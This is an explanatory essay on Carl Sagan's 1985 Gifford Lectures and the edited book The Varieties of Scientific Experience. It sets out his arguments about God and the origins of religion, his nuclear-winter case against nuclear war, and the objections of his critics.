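# Carl Sagan's Gifford Lectures and The Varieties of Scientific Experience

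## The Glasgow lectures, the book and Sagan's argument about God

*The Varieties of Scientific Experience*, subtitled *A Personal View of the Search for God*, is a book of nine lectures on science and religion by the American astronomer Carl Sagan (1934–1996). Sagan gave the lectures at the University of Glasgow in October 1985, under the title "The Search for Who We Are". They were part of the Gifford Lectures, a Scottish series on what people can learn about God by reason. Ann Druyan, his widow and frequent co-author, edited the book, which Penguin published in 2006. Most of it is about God and the evidence for God. The eighth lecture is about nuclear war, which Sagan regarded as a moral and religious question as well as a military one.

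In October 1985 Sagan was fifty and among the most famous scientists in the United States. He ran the Laboratory for Planetary Studies at Cornell University, had won a Pulitzer Prize in 1978 for *The Dragons of Eden*, and had written the television series *Cosmos* with Druyan, according to the biography in Gifford Lectures' *Carl Sagan*. He had also spent two years warning the public about nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that he and his colleagues expected smoke from burning cities to cause in a nuclear war.

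Adam Gifford, a Scottish judge known as Lord Gifford, left money for the Gifford Lectures, a public series on natural theology at Edinburgh, Glasgow, Aberdeen and St Andrews. Natural theology is the study of what people can find out about God from reason, experience and experiment, without revelation. Gifford wanted speakers to handle the subject as a science, "just as chemistry and astronomy are so treated", as an earlier lecturer quotes him in the Gifford Lectures archive. His will also allowed the universities to appoint sceptics and people of no religion, so Sagan, an astronomer who doubted much of what the churches taught, was eligible.

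Penguin Random House advertises the talks as part of the "centennial celebration" of the series. That is true only if the count starts when Gifford signed his will in August 1885, a hundred years before Sagan spoke. The endowment dates from 1887, the year Gifford died, and Friedrich Max Müller gave the first Glasgow lectures in 1888. According to the Gifford Lectures archive, Glasgow celebrated its own centenary in 1988 with six speakers, including Richard Dawkins.

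### From the lecture hall to the book

Sagan spoke in the university's Boyd Orr Lecture Hall, according to Ontelly's *In The Footsteps of Giants*, a listing for a later programme about him. Druyan, who attended every lecture, recalls in her introduction to Sagan's *The Varieties of Scientific Experience* that whoever introduced him would marvel that the audience needed yet more overflow rooms. The transcripts then went into a drawer and were found again years later. The same drawer held notes for a book with the working title *Ethos*, which the couple never wrote, about the spiritual outlook they had drawn from science.

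Druyan says she removed the introductory speeches and a hundred or more transcript notes that only recorded laughter, and took care not to change the meaning of anything Sagan said. The edition also includes material the Glasgow audience never heard, including footnotes on later discoveries, and ends with a selection from the question sessions. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Carl Sagan's Lectures Updated, Re-released* fairly describes the book as "updated and edited".

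The book is an edited version of Sagan's spoken lectures. By Druyan's account, he went through at least twenty drafts of anything he published, but he never revised this text. Where an argument skips a step, readers can't know whether he thought the step unnecessary or would have added it in revision.

Druyan adapted the book's title from *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, which the American psychologist William James based on the Gifford Lectures he gave at Edinburgh at the start of the twentieth century. Sagan admired James's description of religion as a "feeling of being at home in the Universe". Druyan changed "Religious" to "Scientific" to convey that science, too, opens up states of mind that people cannot otherwise reach.

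The nine chapters follow the nine lectures:

1. "Nature and Wonder: A Reconnaissance of Heaven", on the size of the universe
2. "The Retreat from Copernicus: A Modern Loss of Nerve", on how humanity lost its central place
3. "The Organic Universe", on the chemistry of life
4. "Extraterrestrial Intelligence", on whether there are thinking beings elsewhere
5. "Extraterrestrial Folklore: Implications for the Evolution of Religion", on reports of alien visits
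6. "The God Hypothesis", on the proofs of God and the evidence
7. "The Religious Experience", on where religion might have come from
8. "Crimes Against Creation", on nuclear war
9. "The Search", on what people gain by looking beyond their own planet

### A God of a tiny world

Sagan begins with the size of the universe. He estimates that the Milky Way has about 400 billion stars and that there are perhaps hundreds of billions of other galaxies, which makes something like 10²³ stars in all. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *The Varieties of Scientific Experience Quotes*, he complains that virtually no religion has taken a universe of that size into account, even superficially. He calls the God of Western theology "a god of a tiny world and not a god of a galaxy". He draws on Thomas Paine, the eighteenth-century pamphleteer, who wondered why the Almighty, with millions of worlds to look after,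 should come to die on this one because a man and a woman had eaten an apple. Paine also asked whether every other world had its own Eve and serpent.

This argument criticizes how people picture God and leaves open whether God exists. A believer can reply that an infinite creator has attention to spare for a small planet. Sagan partly concedes the point, since he tells the audience that no "particular theological conclusion" comes out of looking at the sky. But he raises one difficulty, which The Marginalian's *The Varieties of Scientific Experience* (2013) quotes at length. Worlds die as well as form, so if life is common in the universe, the destruction of living worlds must be common too. That is hard to reconcile with a deity who takes pains over the welfare of intelligent creatures.

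The second lecture adds history to astronomy. Aristotle had taught that the Earth stands still beneath unchanging heavens. In 1572 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe watched a new star appear and fade, and five years later he showed that a comet was moving among the planets, far above the air where Aristotle had placed it. Copernicus had by then moved the Earth out of the centre. In the 1920s astronomers found that the Sun is far from the centre of its galaxy, and the universe turned out to have no centre. Gallerix's *A summary of "Science and the Search for God" by Carl Sagan* follows the sequence through Darwin, who showed that humans are related to every other animal and plant, to Einstein, whose special relativity has no privileged point of view. Humans are not central in time either, since on Sagan's figures they have existed for less than a thousandth of the Earth's history. He later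 drew up a longer list in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) and called its entries the "Great Demotions", as Halverson (2026) notes in *Carl Sagan as a Theorist of Religion*.

Sagan uses the solar system as an example of how science takes over explanations that once relied on God. Newton saw that the planets all circle the Sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, and he credited God because he could find no natural reason for it. Kant and Laplace each found one. A spinning cloud of gas and dust can shrink freely along its axis, but its rotation resists shrinking towards the axis, so the cloud flattens into a disk. Planets that form in the disk share its plane and direction. Sagan uses the term "God of the Gaps" for a God credited with whatever people cannot yet explain, whose role shrinks as they explain more. The pattern gives good reason to distrust the next argument of this kind, but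 it is an induction from past cases, and it is no argument against people whose belief never depended on such gaps.

The "loss of nerve" in the lecture's title refers to a modern attempt to put humanity back at the center of the universe. Physicists had noticed that the universe has to be much as it is for anyone to be here observing it, and they called this the anthropic principle. In its strongest version, as Sagan puts it, God created the universe so that humans would eventually come about. If humans then destroyed themselves, creating the universe would have been pointless. So anyone who holds the strong version must conclude either that no all-powerful and all-knowing God made the universe, or that humans are not going to destroy themselves. Sagan saw "a dangerous fatalism" in the second conclusion, because people who think God has guaranteed their survival have less reason to work for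 it.

The third lecture, on the chemistry of life, deals with the hurt that this demotion may cause. Sagan ends it with lines by Lillie Emery, a woman in rural Arkansas who had sent him her poems. She tells God that "we are so small down here" and that she needs to believe he created her. Sagan takes the feeling seriously, then asks whether being made only of atoms should lower our view of people or raise our view of matter.

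### Aliens, miracles and used cars

Sagan uses two lectures on extraterrestrials in his course on natural theology as practice for judging claims about God. He thought life elsewhere was a real possibility, because astronomers had found organic matter throughout the cosmos, and he had strong professional reasons to want alien visitors to be real. Yet he told the audience that none of the roughly one million reports of unidentified flying objects since 1947 seemed to correspond to a visit by a spacecraft. The reports illustrate how many sincere people can have a moving experience and be wrong about its cause.

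Sagan asks for the same treatment of miracles, on which he considered the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume to have written the definitive work. Hume's rule was to believe a report of a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false. Sagan calls the right attitude "postjudice", which means withholding judgment until one has examined the evidence. His most everyday example, quoted by the biologist Jerry Coyne in Why Evolution Is True's *Quote of the week* (2012), is buying a used car. Needing a car badly is no reason to trust a particular one, and neither is a friendly salesman. A sensible buyer kicks the tyres, looks under the bonnet and perhaps brings a friend who knows about engines. Sagan asks why anyone should be less careful about the origin of the world or the nature of human beings.

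### The God hypothesis

The sixth lecture applies this standard to God. Sagan calls the claim that God exists the "God hypothesis" and treats it as needing evidence like any other claim. He follows Lord Gifford's terms exactly, defining natural theology as theological knowledge that rests on "reason and experience and experiment alone" (p. 147), according to the summary of the book in the Gifford Lectures archive.

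Sagan first asks what the word "God" means and finds that it has many incompatible meanings. He points out that the Romans called the Christians atheists because the Christians believed in the wrong sort of god. At one end of the range is the God of Spinoza and Einstein, which Sagan takes to be more or less the sum of the laws of physics. Nobody sensible denies that there are laws of physics, so on this definition "no one can possibly be an atheist". That conclusion is true by definition and gives nobody anything to pray to. At the other end is a very large man with a white beard who sits in the sky and counts the fall of every sparrow. Sagan says there is no evidence for him. Most Western believers have in mind a God different from both, who is all-powerful, all-knowing and good, and who hears prayers. Sagan goes quickly through the traditional proofs, which are supposed to support a God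 of that kind, or at least a creator.

Williams, a Christian critic who rejects nearly all of Sagan's conclusions, quotes the steps of Sagan's argument with page numbers in a long review, *Carl Sagan* (2008). The first proof is that everything around us has a cause and the chain of causes cannot go back forever, so there must be a first cause, which is God. Sagan found a version of it in Udayana, an eleventh-century Hindu logician. Sagan replies by asking who made God. If God can always have existed without a maker, perhaps the universe can too, and Sagan sees no obvious reason to prefer one hypothesis to the other.

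Sagan thought that astronomy might eventually help to settle whether the universe had a beginning. In 1985 some cosmologists still favoured an oscillating universe, which expands and collapses in cycles without beginning or end. This was Sagan's favourite model of a universe that had always existed. Druyan's footnote reports that in 1998 two teams of astronomers found the expansion speeding up, which counts against the model. The discovery does not explain why God would not need a cause.

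The German philosopher and mathematician Leibniz argued that explanation must end in a being that exists necessarily, because otherwise we would never reach a sufficient reason at which we could stop. Sagan typed out the passage for *Ethos* and wrote beneath it in red pen, "So don't stop." Leibniz thought that a chain of explanations with no end explains nothing. Sagan was content to leave the chain unfinished and keep working on it. That is a reasonable way to do science, but it doesn't show that Leibniz was wrong.

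The other proofs get shorter treatment:

- From morality: people know right from wrong, so God must have taught them. Sagan replies that natural selection would favour parents who look after their children. That may account for moral behaviour, but it leaves open whether anything is really right or wrong.
- From religious experience: Sagan grants that such experiences happen all over the world and often lead people to reform their lives. He puts them beside the flying saucers, as experiences that can be profound without being accurate.

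Sagan also raises the old problem of evil against the traditional God. He says that evil could not exist if God were benevolent, omniscient and omnipotent. Most philosophers of religion now think it could, since God might have a good reason for permitting it.

Having found the proofs "not very compelling", Sagan asks what good evidence would have looked like. He says that even "a reasonably competent god", without being omnipotent, could have put into an ancient scripture some fact that nobody at the time could have known, for instance that a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it. Readers two thousand years later would have recognised the fact and concluded that a god had put it there. In the Gallerix summary, Sagan also suggests that a god could have written the Ten Commandments on the Moon, ten kilometres to a commandment, for people to find once they had telescopes, or put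 a crucifix a hundred kilometres long in orbit around the Earth.

A listener asked afterwards why an omnipotent being would want to leave evidence at all. Sagan agreed that there was no reason to expect it, and added that "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Williams treats this as a surrender. It is a large concession, because missing evidence counts against something only if we would expect to find it. Sagan's argument still counts against a God who wanted people to believe on the strength of evidence, since such a God has provided it strangely badly, but not against one who would rather stay hidden. This narrower conclusion fits the end of the lecture, where Sagan turns to Protagoras, the Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, who professed to have no means of knowing whether the gods exist.

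### Where religion might have come from

In the seventh lecture, Sagan tries to explain why so many people believe when the evidence is so thin. He warns that nobody was there to watch religion begin and that he can offer only "differing degrees of plausibility". He starts from animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things. Like James Frazer, the anthropologist and earlier Gifford lecturer, he supposes that people who believed in a god of the thunderbolt would try to calm the god to avoid being struck. In this account, sacrifice and ritual grew out of such efforts and gave people the illusion of some control over nature.

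Sagan also draws on an idea about childhood from Freud. Small children think their parents know everything and can do anything. They grow up and find out otherwise, but some part of them still wants a figure like that.

The third ingredient is chemistry, the most speculative part of his argument. Some drugs bring on religious experiences, so Sagan suggests that the body may make a molecule that does the same. In a passage quoted in Numenware's *Sagan on neurotheology*, he names it "theophorin" but admits that nobody has discovered it and that it may not exist. To explain why such a molecule would evolve, he points out that religious experience typically includes awe before a power vastly greater than oneself, which he thinks sounds like a feeling that would help an animal fit into a dominance hierarchy, the ranking that determines which animals give way to others in many species. There is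 a partial precedent in opium, which works on the brain because the body makes similar substances itself. But a drug can also produce an experience by disturbing a system that evolved for something else, so inferring theophorin from the effects of drugs like peyote is a guess, though Sagan says experiments could test it.

Sagan also compares societies. He describes the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert as having little hierarchy and rarely making war, and the Jivaro of the Amazon as torturing their enemies and believing in a supreme creator. The neuropsychologist James Prescott had reported that cultures which hug their children and tolerate adolescent sex tend to be peaceful, while those which do neither tend to be violent and hierarchical. Sagan repeats the finding but reminds the audience that a correlation does not show what causes what. He concludes only that humans are predisposed both to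 hierarchy and to its opposite.

This account matters because, if Sagan is right, people easily defer to a powerful figure and find it hard to question one. It would not show that religion is false, since a belief with a humble origin can still be true. Even Williams credits Sagan with not arguing otherwise.

### Informed worship

At the end of the first lecture, on page 31, Sagan had already given his reason for making the effort. Some religious people find it arrogant to pry into how the universe works. He answers that humility is the right response to the universe, so long as it doesn't stop anyone from studying what they admire. He asks whether a creator would prefer "a kind of sodden blockhead who worships while understanding nothing" or someone who admired the real universe in all its intricacy. He suggests that science is at least in part "informed worship", a reverence for the universe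 based on knowing something about it.

Sagan then argues that people ought to go on inquiring whether or not a God of roughly the traditional sort exists. If such a God exists, human curiosity and intelligence are gifts from that God, and suppressing them would be ungrateful. If not, they are the essential tools for managing human survival "in an extremely dangerous time". The argument is similar in form to Pascal's wager, in which the seventeenth-century mathematician argued that anyone unsure about God should bet on belief. Sagan's version does not require people to believe either way, which is why he could offer it to a mixed audience and why the agnostic ending of the sixth lecture does not weaken it.

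The first branch is weaker. It needs a God who wants people to look into everything, and most of Sagan's support for that is the line about the blockhead. But a giver may attach conditions to a gift, and in Genesis God forbids the fruit of the tree of the knowledge of good and evil. The second branch relies on the fact that the time was extremely dangerous and that thinking could make it less so. Intelligence had also produced the danger, as Sagan knew. He remarked that if humans destroyed themselves with nuclear weapons, one could make a case that all the other animals were smarter. By the eighth lecture he had to say what curiosity and intelligence could do about tens of thousands of warheads, and what religious people in particular could do.

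## Sagan's case that nuclear war is a moral and religious question

In the eighth lecture, "Crimes Against Creation", Sagan turns from what people can know about God to what they should do about nuclear weapons. He argues on page 194 that unquestioned tradition is a poor guide in the modern world, and that wisdom now lies in "the vigorous and skeptical and creative investigation of a wide variety of alternatives", a line the Gifford Lectures archive quotes in its summary. He had already applied this approach to the proofs of God, and here he applies it to nuclear strategy and then to the religions' own record.

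Sagan makes the moral argument on pages 204 to 209, which Williams quotes at length. He had set out much of the science and arithmetic behind it two years before the lectures, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983), published in *Foreign Affairs*, a journal for diplomats and policymakers. He thanked Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, and the Benedictine nun Joan Chittister, among others, for discussing the essay or reviewing a draft.

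### Ten strategic weapons for every city

Sagan told his audience that the world had 55,000 nuclear weapons. Some 20,000 to 22,000 were strategic weapons, meant for an adversary's homeland rather than a battlefield, and were "poised for as rapid delivery as possible". Ernest Lefever, a foreign-policy scholar who disliked the lecture, gives these figures in a 2007 review for the Ethics and Public Policy Center. He adds that the two superpowers could have destroyed every city on Earth and still had 18,000 strategic weapons left, which implies about 2,000 cities. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sagan wrote that fewer than 2,500 cities had more than 100,000 people.

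One weapon per city is a rough measure, but the roughness hardly matters because about ten strategic weapons were available for each city. The Hiroshima bomb, which killed between 100,000 and 200,000 people, had a yield of about 12 kilotons, equivalent to 12,000 tons of TNT. A typical thermonuclear weapon of the early 1980s yielded about 500 kilotons. Some submarine missiles carried warheads of only 40 kilotons, and destroying a city the size of Moscow would have taken several of them.

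The stockpiles have shrunk since. An editor's footnote in the 2006 book gives a world total of about 20,000 weapons, "still roughly ten times what would be necessary to destroy our global civilization", which implies that about 2,000 would be enough. That is the top of the range Sagan gave in 1983, when he estimated very roughly that 500 to 2,000 warheads could bring on a nuclear winter. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that there were about 12,200 weapons in January 2025, still about six times the number implied by the footnote.

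### From burning cities to failed harvests

Sagan came to the subject through his work on Mars. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article in the Sunday magazine *Parade*, Sagan (1983) explained that he and his colleagues had learned to calculate how far dust in the Martian atmosphere should cool the surface. He then applied the method to volcanic eruptions on Earth with James Pollack and Brian Toon of NASA, both former students of his according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. The calculated cooling was generally a fraction of a degree, in good agreement with the measurements. Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years, and the meteorologist Thomas Ackerman joined them to work out what a nuclear war would do.

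The study became known as TTAPS, from the five authors' initials. Sagan's name comes last, but he explained the results to newspaper readers and policymakers. HISTORY.com's *The journal "Science" publishes first academic report on nuclear winter* (2022) dates the paper's publication in *Science* to 23 December 1983. Scientists had announced the findings several weeks earlier, at a conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November.

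The process starts with fire. Sagan expected cities to burn even if neither side targeted them as such, because airfields, command centres, refineries and arms factories are often in or near them. A burning city gives off enormous amounts of black, oily smoke. If a firestorm develops, the rising hot air can carry some of the soot into the stratosphere, above the weather. Explosions at ground level also throw up fine dust.

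Soot absorbs sunlight, so the smoky layer warms while the ground beneath it turns dark and cold. Warm air hardly mixes with cold air below it, so the particles may take a long time to fall. Winds would carry them across the equator within weeks. Nuclear tests before 1963 had released hundreds of megatons without any such effect. Sagan's explanation is that governments spread their tests over many years and held them above deserts, atolls and tundra, where there was little to burn.

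The study's main case is a war of 10,400 explosions with a total yield of 5,000 megatons. In the model, land in the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 40°C, compared with a typical drop of about 10°C in an ice age, and daylight fell to a few per cent of normal. The authors were most surprised by the result for a much smaller war, in which 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit the centres of 100 cities. Although these warheads had less than 1 per cent of the explosive power of the strategic arsenals, they still caused cooling on the scale of an ice age that lasted only months.

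Crops would fail long before temperatures fell that far. Sagan estimated that 1°C of cooling would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and that 12 to 15°C would end wheat and maize growing in the United States even if every farm and railway still worked. American cities had about a week's supply of food. People would also starve in countries that had not been bombed, because North America was the main reliable exporter of grain. Japan, for example, imported three-quarters of its food. In the sea, plankton would stop growing in the dark, and the fish that depend on it would die. When the soot cleared, dangerous amounts of ultraviolet light would pass through an ozone layer damaged by the fireballs.

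These predictions gave countries outside the quarrel a stake in it. Sagan named India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia as countries that could collapse without a single bomb falling on their territory. He returned to the point in a speech at Gettysburg, *50th re-dedication of the Eternal Light Peace Memorial*, where he recalled Jennie Wade, a civilian who was at home during the battle, about to bake bread, when a shot came through two closed doors and killed her. He said a nuclear war would have "billions of Jennie Wades". The predictions also meant that a government that launched a large first strike would destroy its own country, even if the other side never fired back.

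Sagan wrote at the start of the essay that "apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence" than other claims, which is close to what he later told his Glasgow audience about miracles. Nobody could run the experiment, so the evidence came from a fairly simple computer model. It tracked the vertical movement of the particles but ignored their horizontal spread. Preliminary estimates suggested that air circulation would reduce the northern cooling by about 30 per cent, from a drop of 40°C to one of 30°C. Sagan left out this correction as a margin of safety. He also left out effects that might keep the soot in the air for longer.

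Forty biologists met in April 1983 to assess the results. They concluded that in a large war the extinction of *Homo sapiens* "cannot be excluded", a much weaker claim than that it is likely. Later modelling has revised the climate estimates, but Sagan's moral argument depends only on extinction being possible.

### Why extinction is different

The core of the lecture, on pages 204 and 205, comes down to four steps:

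1. Extinction is a different kind of loss from mass death. "Extinction undoes the human enterprise," Sagan says, because it makes pointless everything our ancestors did over hundreds of thousands or millions of years. It also rules out everyone who would have come after us.
2. Human beings are now able to cause it.
3. Every religion needs living people. Preserving life is essential "if religion is to continue. Or anything else."
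4. Preserving life is therefore the issue "above all others" on which religions "can be calibrated, can be judged".

The third step lets Sagan, an agnostic, make demands on believers without asking them to give up a doctrine or accept one of his. Like his argument that people should keep inquiring whether or not God exists, it is meant for everyone in the hall. He takes the word "calibrated" from science. Scientists calibrate a thermometer by checking it against a known temperature, and Sagan proposes to check religions against what they do for human survival. Williams, for one, denies that survival should be the standard.

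Sagan had put a number on the lost descendants in the *Foreign Affairs* essay. Some people had argued that several hundred million deaths and the death of everyone on Earth differ by only one order of magnitude, a factor of about ten. Sagan thought this left out most of the people concerned. He assumed that a successful species lasts about ten million years, that a lifetime is about 100 years and that the population stays the same. He doesn't state the population, but his answer implies about five billion, slightly more than were alive in 1983. The sum is then:

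- 10 million years ÷ 100 years per lifetime = 100,000 lifetimes, one after another
- 100,000 lifetimes × 5 billion people = 500 trillion future people
- 500 trillion ÷ 500 million = 1 million

The last line compares extinction with a war that kills 500 million people. By this measure extinction is a million times worse.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that humanity has ten million years left. If it had only 10,000, the same calculation would give 500 billion future people, and extinction would be a thousand times worse than the smaller war. That is still a hundred times the factor of ten that Sagan was arguing against. The size of the numbers also helps to explain why it was enough for him that extinction "cannot be excluded". A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 500 trillion people is an expected loss of 500 billion, far more than the Earth's population. Sagan doesn't make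 this calculation, but he says that in so grave a matter it is wise to contemplate the worst, especially when its probability "is not extremely small".

Philosophers disagree about whether people who are never born count as a loss, since it is difficult to say whom their absence harms. Sagan offers the figure only "if we are required to calibrate extinction in numerical terms", and alongside it he lists culture, science, the evolutionary history of the planet and the significance of our ancestors' lives. On page 204 of the lectures, he says that if past generations struggled for anything, "it was the survival of our species". Someone who gives no weight to the unborn can still accept this argument about our ancestors.

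### Loving the enemy and expecting the end

Sagan found that governments calling themselves Christian failed to meet their own standards. He took the command to love one's enemies literally. Christianity, he said, tells people to love their enemies and not just tolerate them, with "No ifs, ands, or buts" (pp. 208–209). He regarded this as an unusually strong statement of the Golden Rule, the precept of treating others as one wishes to be treated, and he thought it set Christianity apart.

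In *A Familiar and Prescient Voice, Brought to Life*, the New York Times writer Dennis Overbye reports Sagan saying that no allegedly Christian nation had made the Golden Rule the basis of its foreign policy. The nuclear powers relied on deterrence, preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. This is called mutually assured destruction when each side can destroy the other. Sagan granted that Christianity asks people to love their enemy and added, "It certainly doesn't say that you should vaporize his children."

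A defender of deterrence would answer that nobody intends to vaporize any children. The threat exists so that neither side will ever have to carry it out, and the children are safe as long as it works. Sagan would have to reply that it may stop working. In the 1983 essay he lists ways a war could escalate without anyone wanting it to, including communications failures, panic and leaders having to make instant decisions about millions of lives. He also says that even most military planners thought a "small" nuclear war almost impossible to contain. The disagreement about love of enemies is therefore partly about how likely deterrence is to fail. It is also about whether a Christian may make such a threat at all, however well deterrence has worked so far.

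Sagan also worried that a fundamentalist in charge of nuclear weapons might not try very hard to prevent a nuclear war. Such a leader might believe that Armageddon, the final battle foretold in the Book of Revelation, is God's plan. "He might be interested to see what that would be like," Sagan says in the passage Overbye quotes. "Why slow it down?"

The opposite belief can have the same effect. Christianity Today's *One Cheer for Carl Sagan* (1986) describes a Christian speaker who argued that believers need not fear nuclear destruction, because God is in control and the world will not end that way. Sagan had warned about this fatalism in his second lecture. Christians need not hold either belief, and many think that God acts through what people do.

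On pages 205 to 207, Sagan also credits religious people with helping to abolish slavery in the United States and elsewhere, and religions with playing a fundamental part in India's independence movement and the American civil rights movement. Lefever notes with disapproval that Sagan's guides for world politics were Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Lefever also objects to Sagan's remark that religions "historically played the role of making people content with their lot". He complains that Sagan doesn't explain how often religious zeal has helped the enslaved and the poor, which is hard to reconcile with Sagan's examples on pages 205 to 207.

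Sagan expects religions to be useful again for practical reasons. Because they have a great many members, they can provide role models and show that "acts of conscience are creditable, are respectable". Someone who objects to nuclear policy is harder to dismiss as a crank when their whole congregation objects too. Religions can also combat fatalism, give people hope and remind them of their bond with human beings everywhere. In the essay, Sagan had described how most people cope with the prospect of nuclear war by putting it out of their heads, because there seems to be nothing they can do. A church that persuaded its members they could do something would remove that reason for denial.

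The historical examples are encouraging, but they don't match the nuclear case closely. A single country could abolish slavery or segregation by changing its own laws. Sagan wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size, below the level that could cause a nuclear winter, which required the two governments to agree. American churchgoers could vote, lobby and march at home, but they had little influence over the officially atheist Soviet government. Sagan told the audience that religions can speak truth to power, but by Overbye's account he thought they rarely do.

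## Where critics dispute the nuclear lecture

Sagan's critics share his opposition to nuclear war, but they disagree with him about whether survival should be the highest value, whether smoke from such a war would chill the planet, what made the Soviet Union negotiate, and what churches could do about the nuclear threat.

### Whether survival can be the standard

Williams thinks Sagan has no grounds for claiming that we have a duty to survive. On page 227 Sagan denies that anyone outside humanity gives it a purpose. "We make our purpose," he says, and he calls it a "dereliction of duty" to look for one elsewhere. Williams answers that if nobody has given us a purpose, there is no duty to neglect. He argues that survival is then only Sagan's preference, and that a person who would rather push "the big red destruct button" is no less justified.

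Sagan comes closest to an answer on the same page, where he says that people have obligations to guarantee their purposes, and that one of these is to survive. On that reading, survival is a means to other ends. People have to survive if they want to raise children, cure a disease or go to church next year. Almost everyone therefore has a reason to prevent a nuclear war, though somebody who wants nothing from the future does not.

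Sagan could have given a better reply, which is that having a purpose is different from having a duty. Someone can believe that nobody assigned humanity a task and still believe that it is wrong to burn a city, because of what the fire does to the people in it. A person who launches a nuclear war is also not on equal terms with everyone else, since his choice puts an end to all of theirs. Williams would ask what makes that wrong if there is no God. Philosophers have argued about this for centuries, and many of them think cruelty would be wrong whether or not God exists. Sagan doesn't contradict himself, but he never offered a theory of ethics, and Williams is right that he leaves the duty to survive without a foundation.

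A similar gap separates Sagan's facts from his conclusions. The amount of soot a burning city makes is a matter of fact, and facts alone can't prove that anyone ought to do anything. David Hume, Sagan's authority on miracles, made this point famous. In *Cosmos* and other popular books, Sagan tends to bridge the gap with a story about humanity growing up, in which violence belongs to its reptilian past and science and spaceflight to its adulthood. Biologists do not think that evolution has a goal, so it can't be a guide to what people should choose. "Crimes Against Creation" is less exposed to this objection. It starts from things the audience already valued, such as their religion and their ancestors' work, and adds the facts about what a war would do to them. Those values allow it to reach a conclusion about what people ought to do, though it won't persuade a listener who doesn't share them.

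Williams's other argument is stronger. Sagan says that extinction "makes pointless the activities of all our ancestors", and on the same page he says that most species become extinct. On that reasoning, human activities are already pointless unless humans last forever, and a nuclear war would only make extinction come sooner.

Taken literally, Sagan's sentence has to be rejected, but he didn't need it, and it conflicts with his own arithmetic. His 1983 count of 500 trillion future people assumed that humanity would last ten million years and then end, so he was treating a finite future as enormously valuable. Murder is a terrible wrong because of the years it takes from the victim, even though everyone dies eventually. Sagan could have made the same argument about the extinction of a species and kept nearly everything else in the lecture.

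Williams also doubts that past generations struggled for the survival of the species. He is surely right, since most of them never thought about it and worked instead for their families, their cities or their salvation. But many of those aims required descendants, which is enough for Sagan's argument about ancestors. Williams adds that if Christianity is true, there is more to reality than the cosmos, so religion does not depend on the preservation of life on Earth. That is a fair answer to Sagan's claim that every religion needs living people, but it doesn't justify believers in risking other people's lives.

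The editorial in Christianity Today responds to a 1985 magazine article about Halley's Comet, not to the lectures. Sagan and Druyan ended the article by hoping that people would learn to act, "before all else, for the species and the planet". The editorial writer agrees that Christians must battle for peace as strenuously as Sagan, but rejects "before all else", arguing that some values matter more than human life, including liberty, and especially the liberty to worship God. For this reason, the writer says, most Christians cannot support unqualified pacifism or unilateral disarmament.

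People rightly admire martyrs for liberty, who give up their own lives. But a government that risks nuclear war for liberty also risks the lives of people in countries that have no part in the quarrel, and a war that killed everyone would end liberty too. The editorial makes more sense as the claim that a small risk of war may be worth taking to hold off a tyranny. Sagan did not have to reject that claim outright, because he wasn't asking the United States to disarm alone.

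Sagan also refused to treat survival as an excuse for everything. When the Jewish Telegraphic Agency asked him whether Israel's struggle for survival justified its alleged military cooperation with South Africa, he asked whether everything was permissible "in terms of perceived national survival". He didn't say whether similar limits apply to protecting the survival of the species. No observation could settle how survival ranks against liberty, but both positions would have been more exact if the editorial writer had said how large a risk of extinction liberty is worth and Sagan had said what he would refuse to do to prevent extinction.

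### Whether smoke would chill the planet

Sagan's best-known scientific opponent was Edward Teller, who had discussed the 1983 essay with him. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, recounts that Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller argued that there were too many unknowns for anyone to say how much a war would cool the climate, though he did not directly contradict the finding that it could. His objection is serious because Sagan wanted governments to rebuild their strategy on a prediction with many steps, from the fires to the harvests, and a mistake about any one of them could spoil the result.

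Sagan answered this the month before he spoke in Glasgow, in a talk to doctors and scientists titled *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War* (Sagan, 1986). He borrowed a comparison with Russian roulette, in which a man puts a revolver to his head without knowing how many of its six chambers are loaded, though probably at least one is. His doubt about the number is no reason to pull the trigger. Sagan also accused his opponents of inconsistency, because military planners assumed the worst about what the Soviet Union might do but wanted to assume the best about the smoke.

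The comparison is a good argument for caution, but it assumes that at least one chamber is loaded, which depends on the evidence. Later research predicted milder but longer-lasting cold. In 1985, Sagan reported that most estimates of continental cooling after a summer war were 10 to 25°C, compared with an uncorrected 40°C in the main case of 1983. He had also become less pessimistic about Canadian wheat, reporting that two or three degrees of cooling would do the crop little harm, though one more degree would make it fail altogether.

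Interest faded when the Cold War ended. It revived in 2007, when several scientists from the 1980s began to model smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. According to Ross, they also found that a war between the United States and Russia could still cool the Earth as much as the coldest part of the last ice age, despite cuts to both arsenals. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* that the soot stays in the atmosphere for more than a decade in current models. *Nuclear war nuclear winter and the food system*, a short survey of the field, dates the lowest temperatures to two or three years after the war. In Sagan's example of 100 burning cities, the cold lasted only months.

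Several bad harvests in a row are much harder to survive than one. In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) fed climate results into models of crops, livestock and fisheries, and worked out how much food each country would have after it had eaten its stores. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Cutting food waste would help only a little. On this evidence, Sagan was right about the point that mattered most to his Glasgow audience, that a nuclear war could starve countries where no bombs fell.

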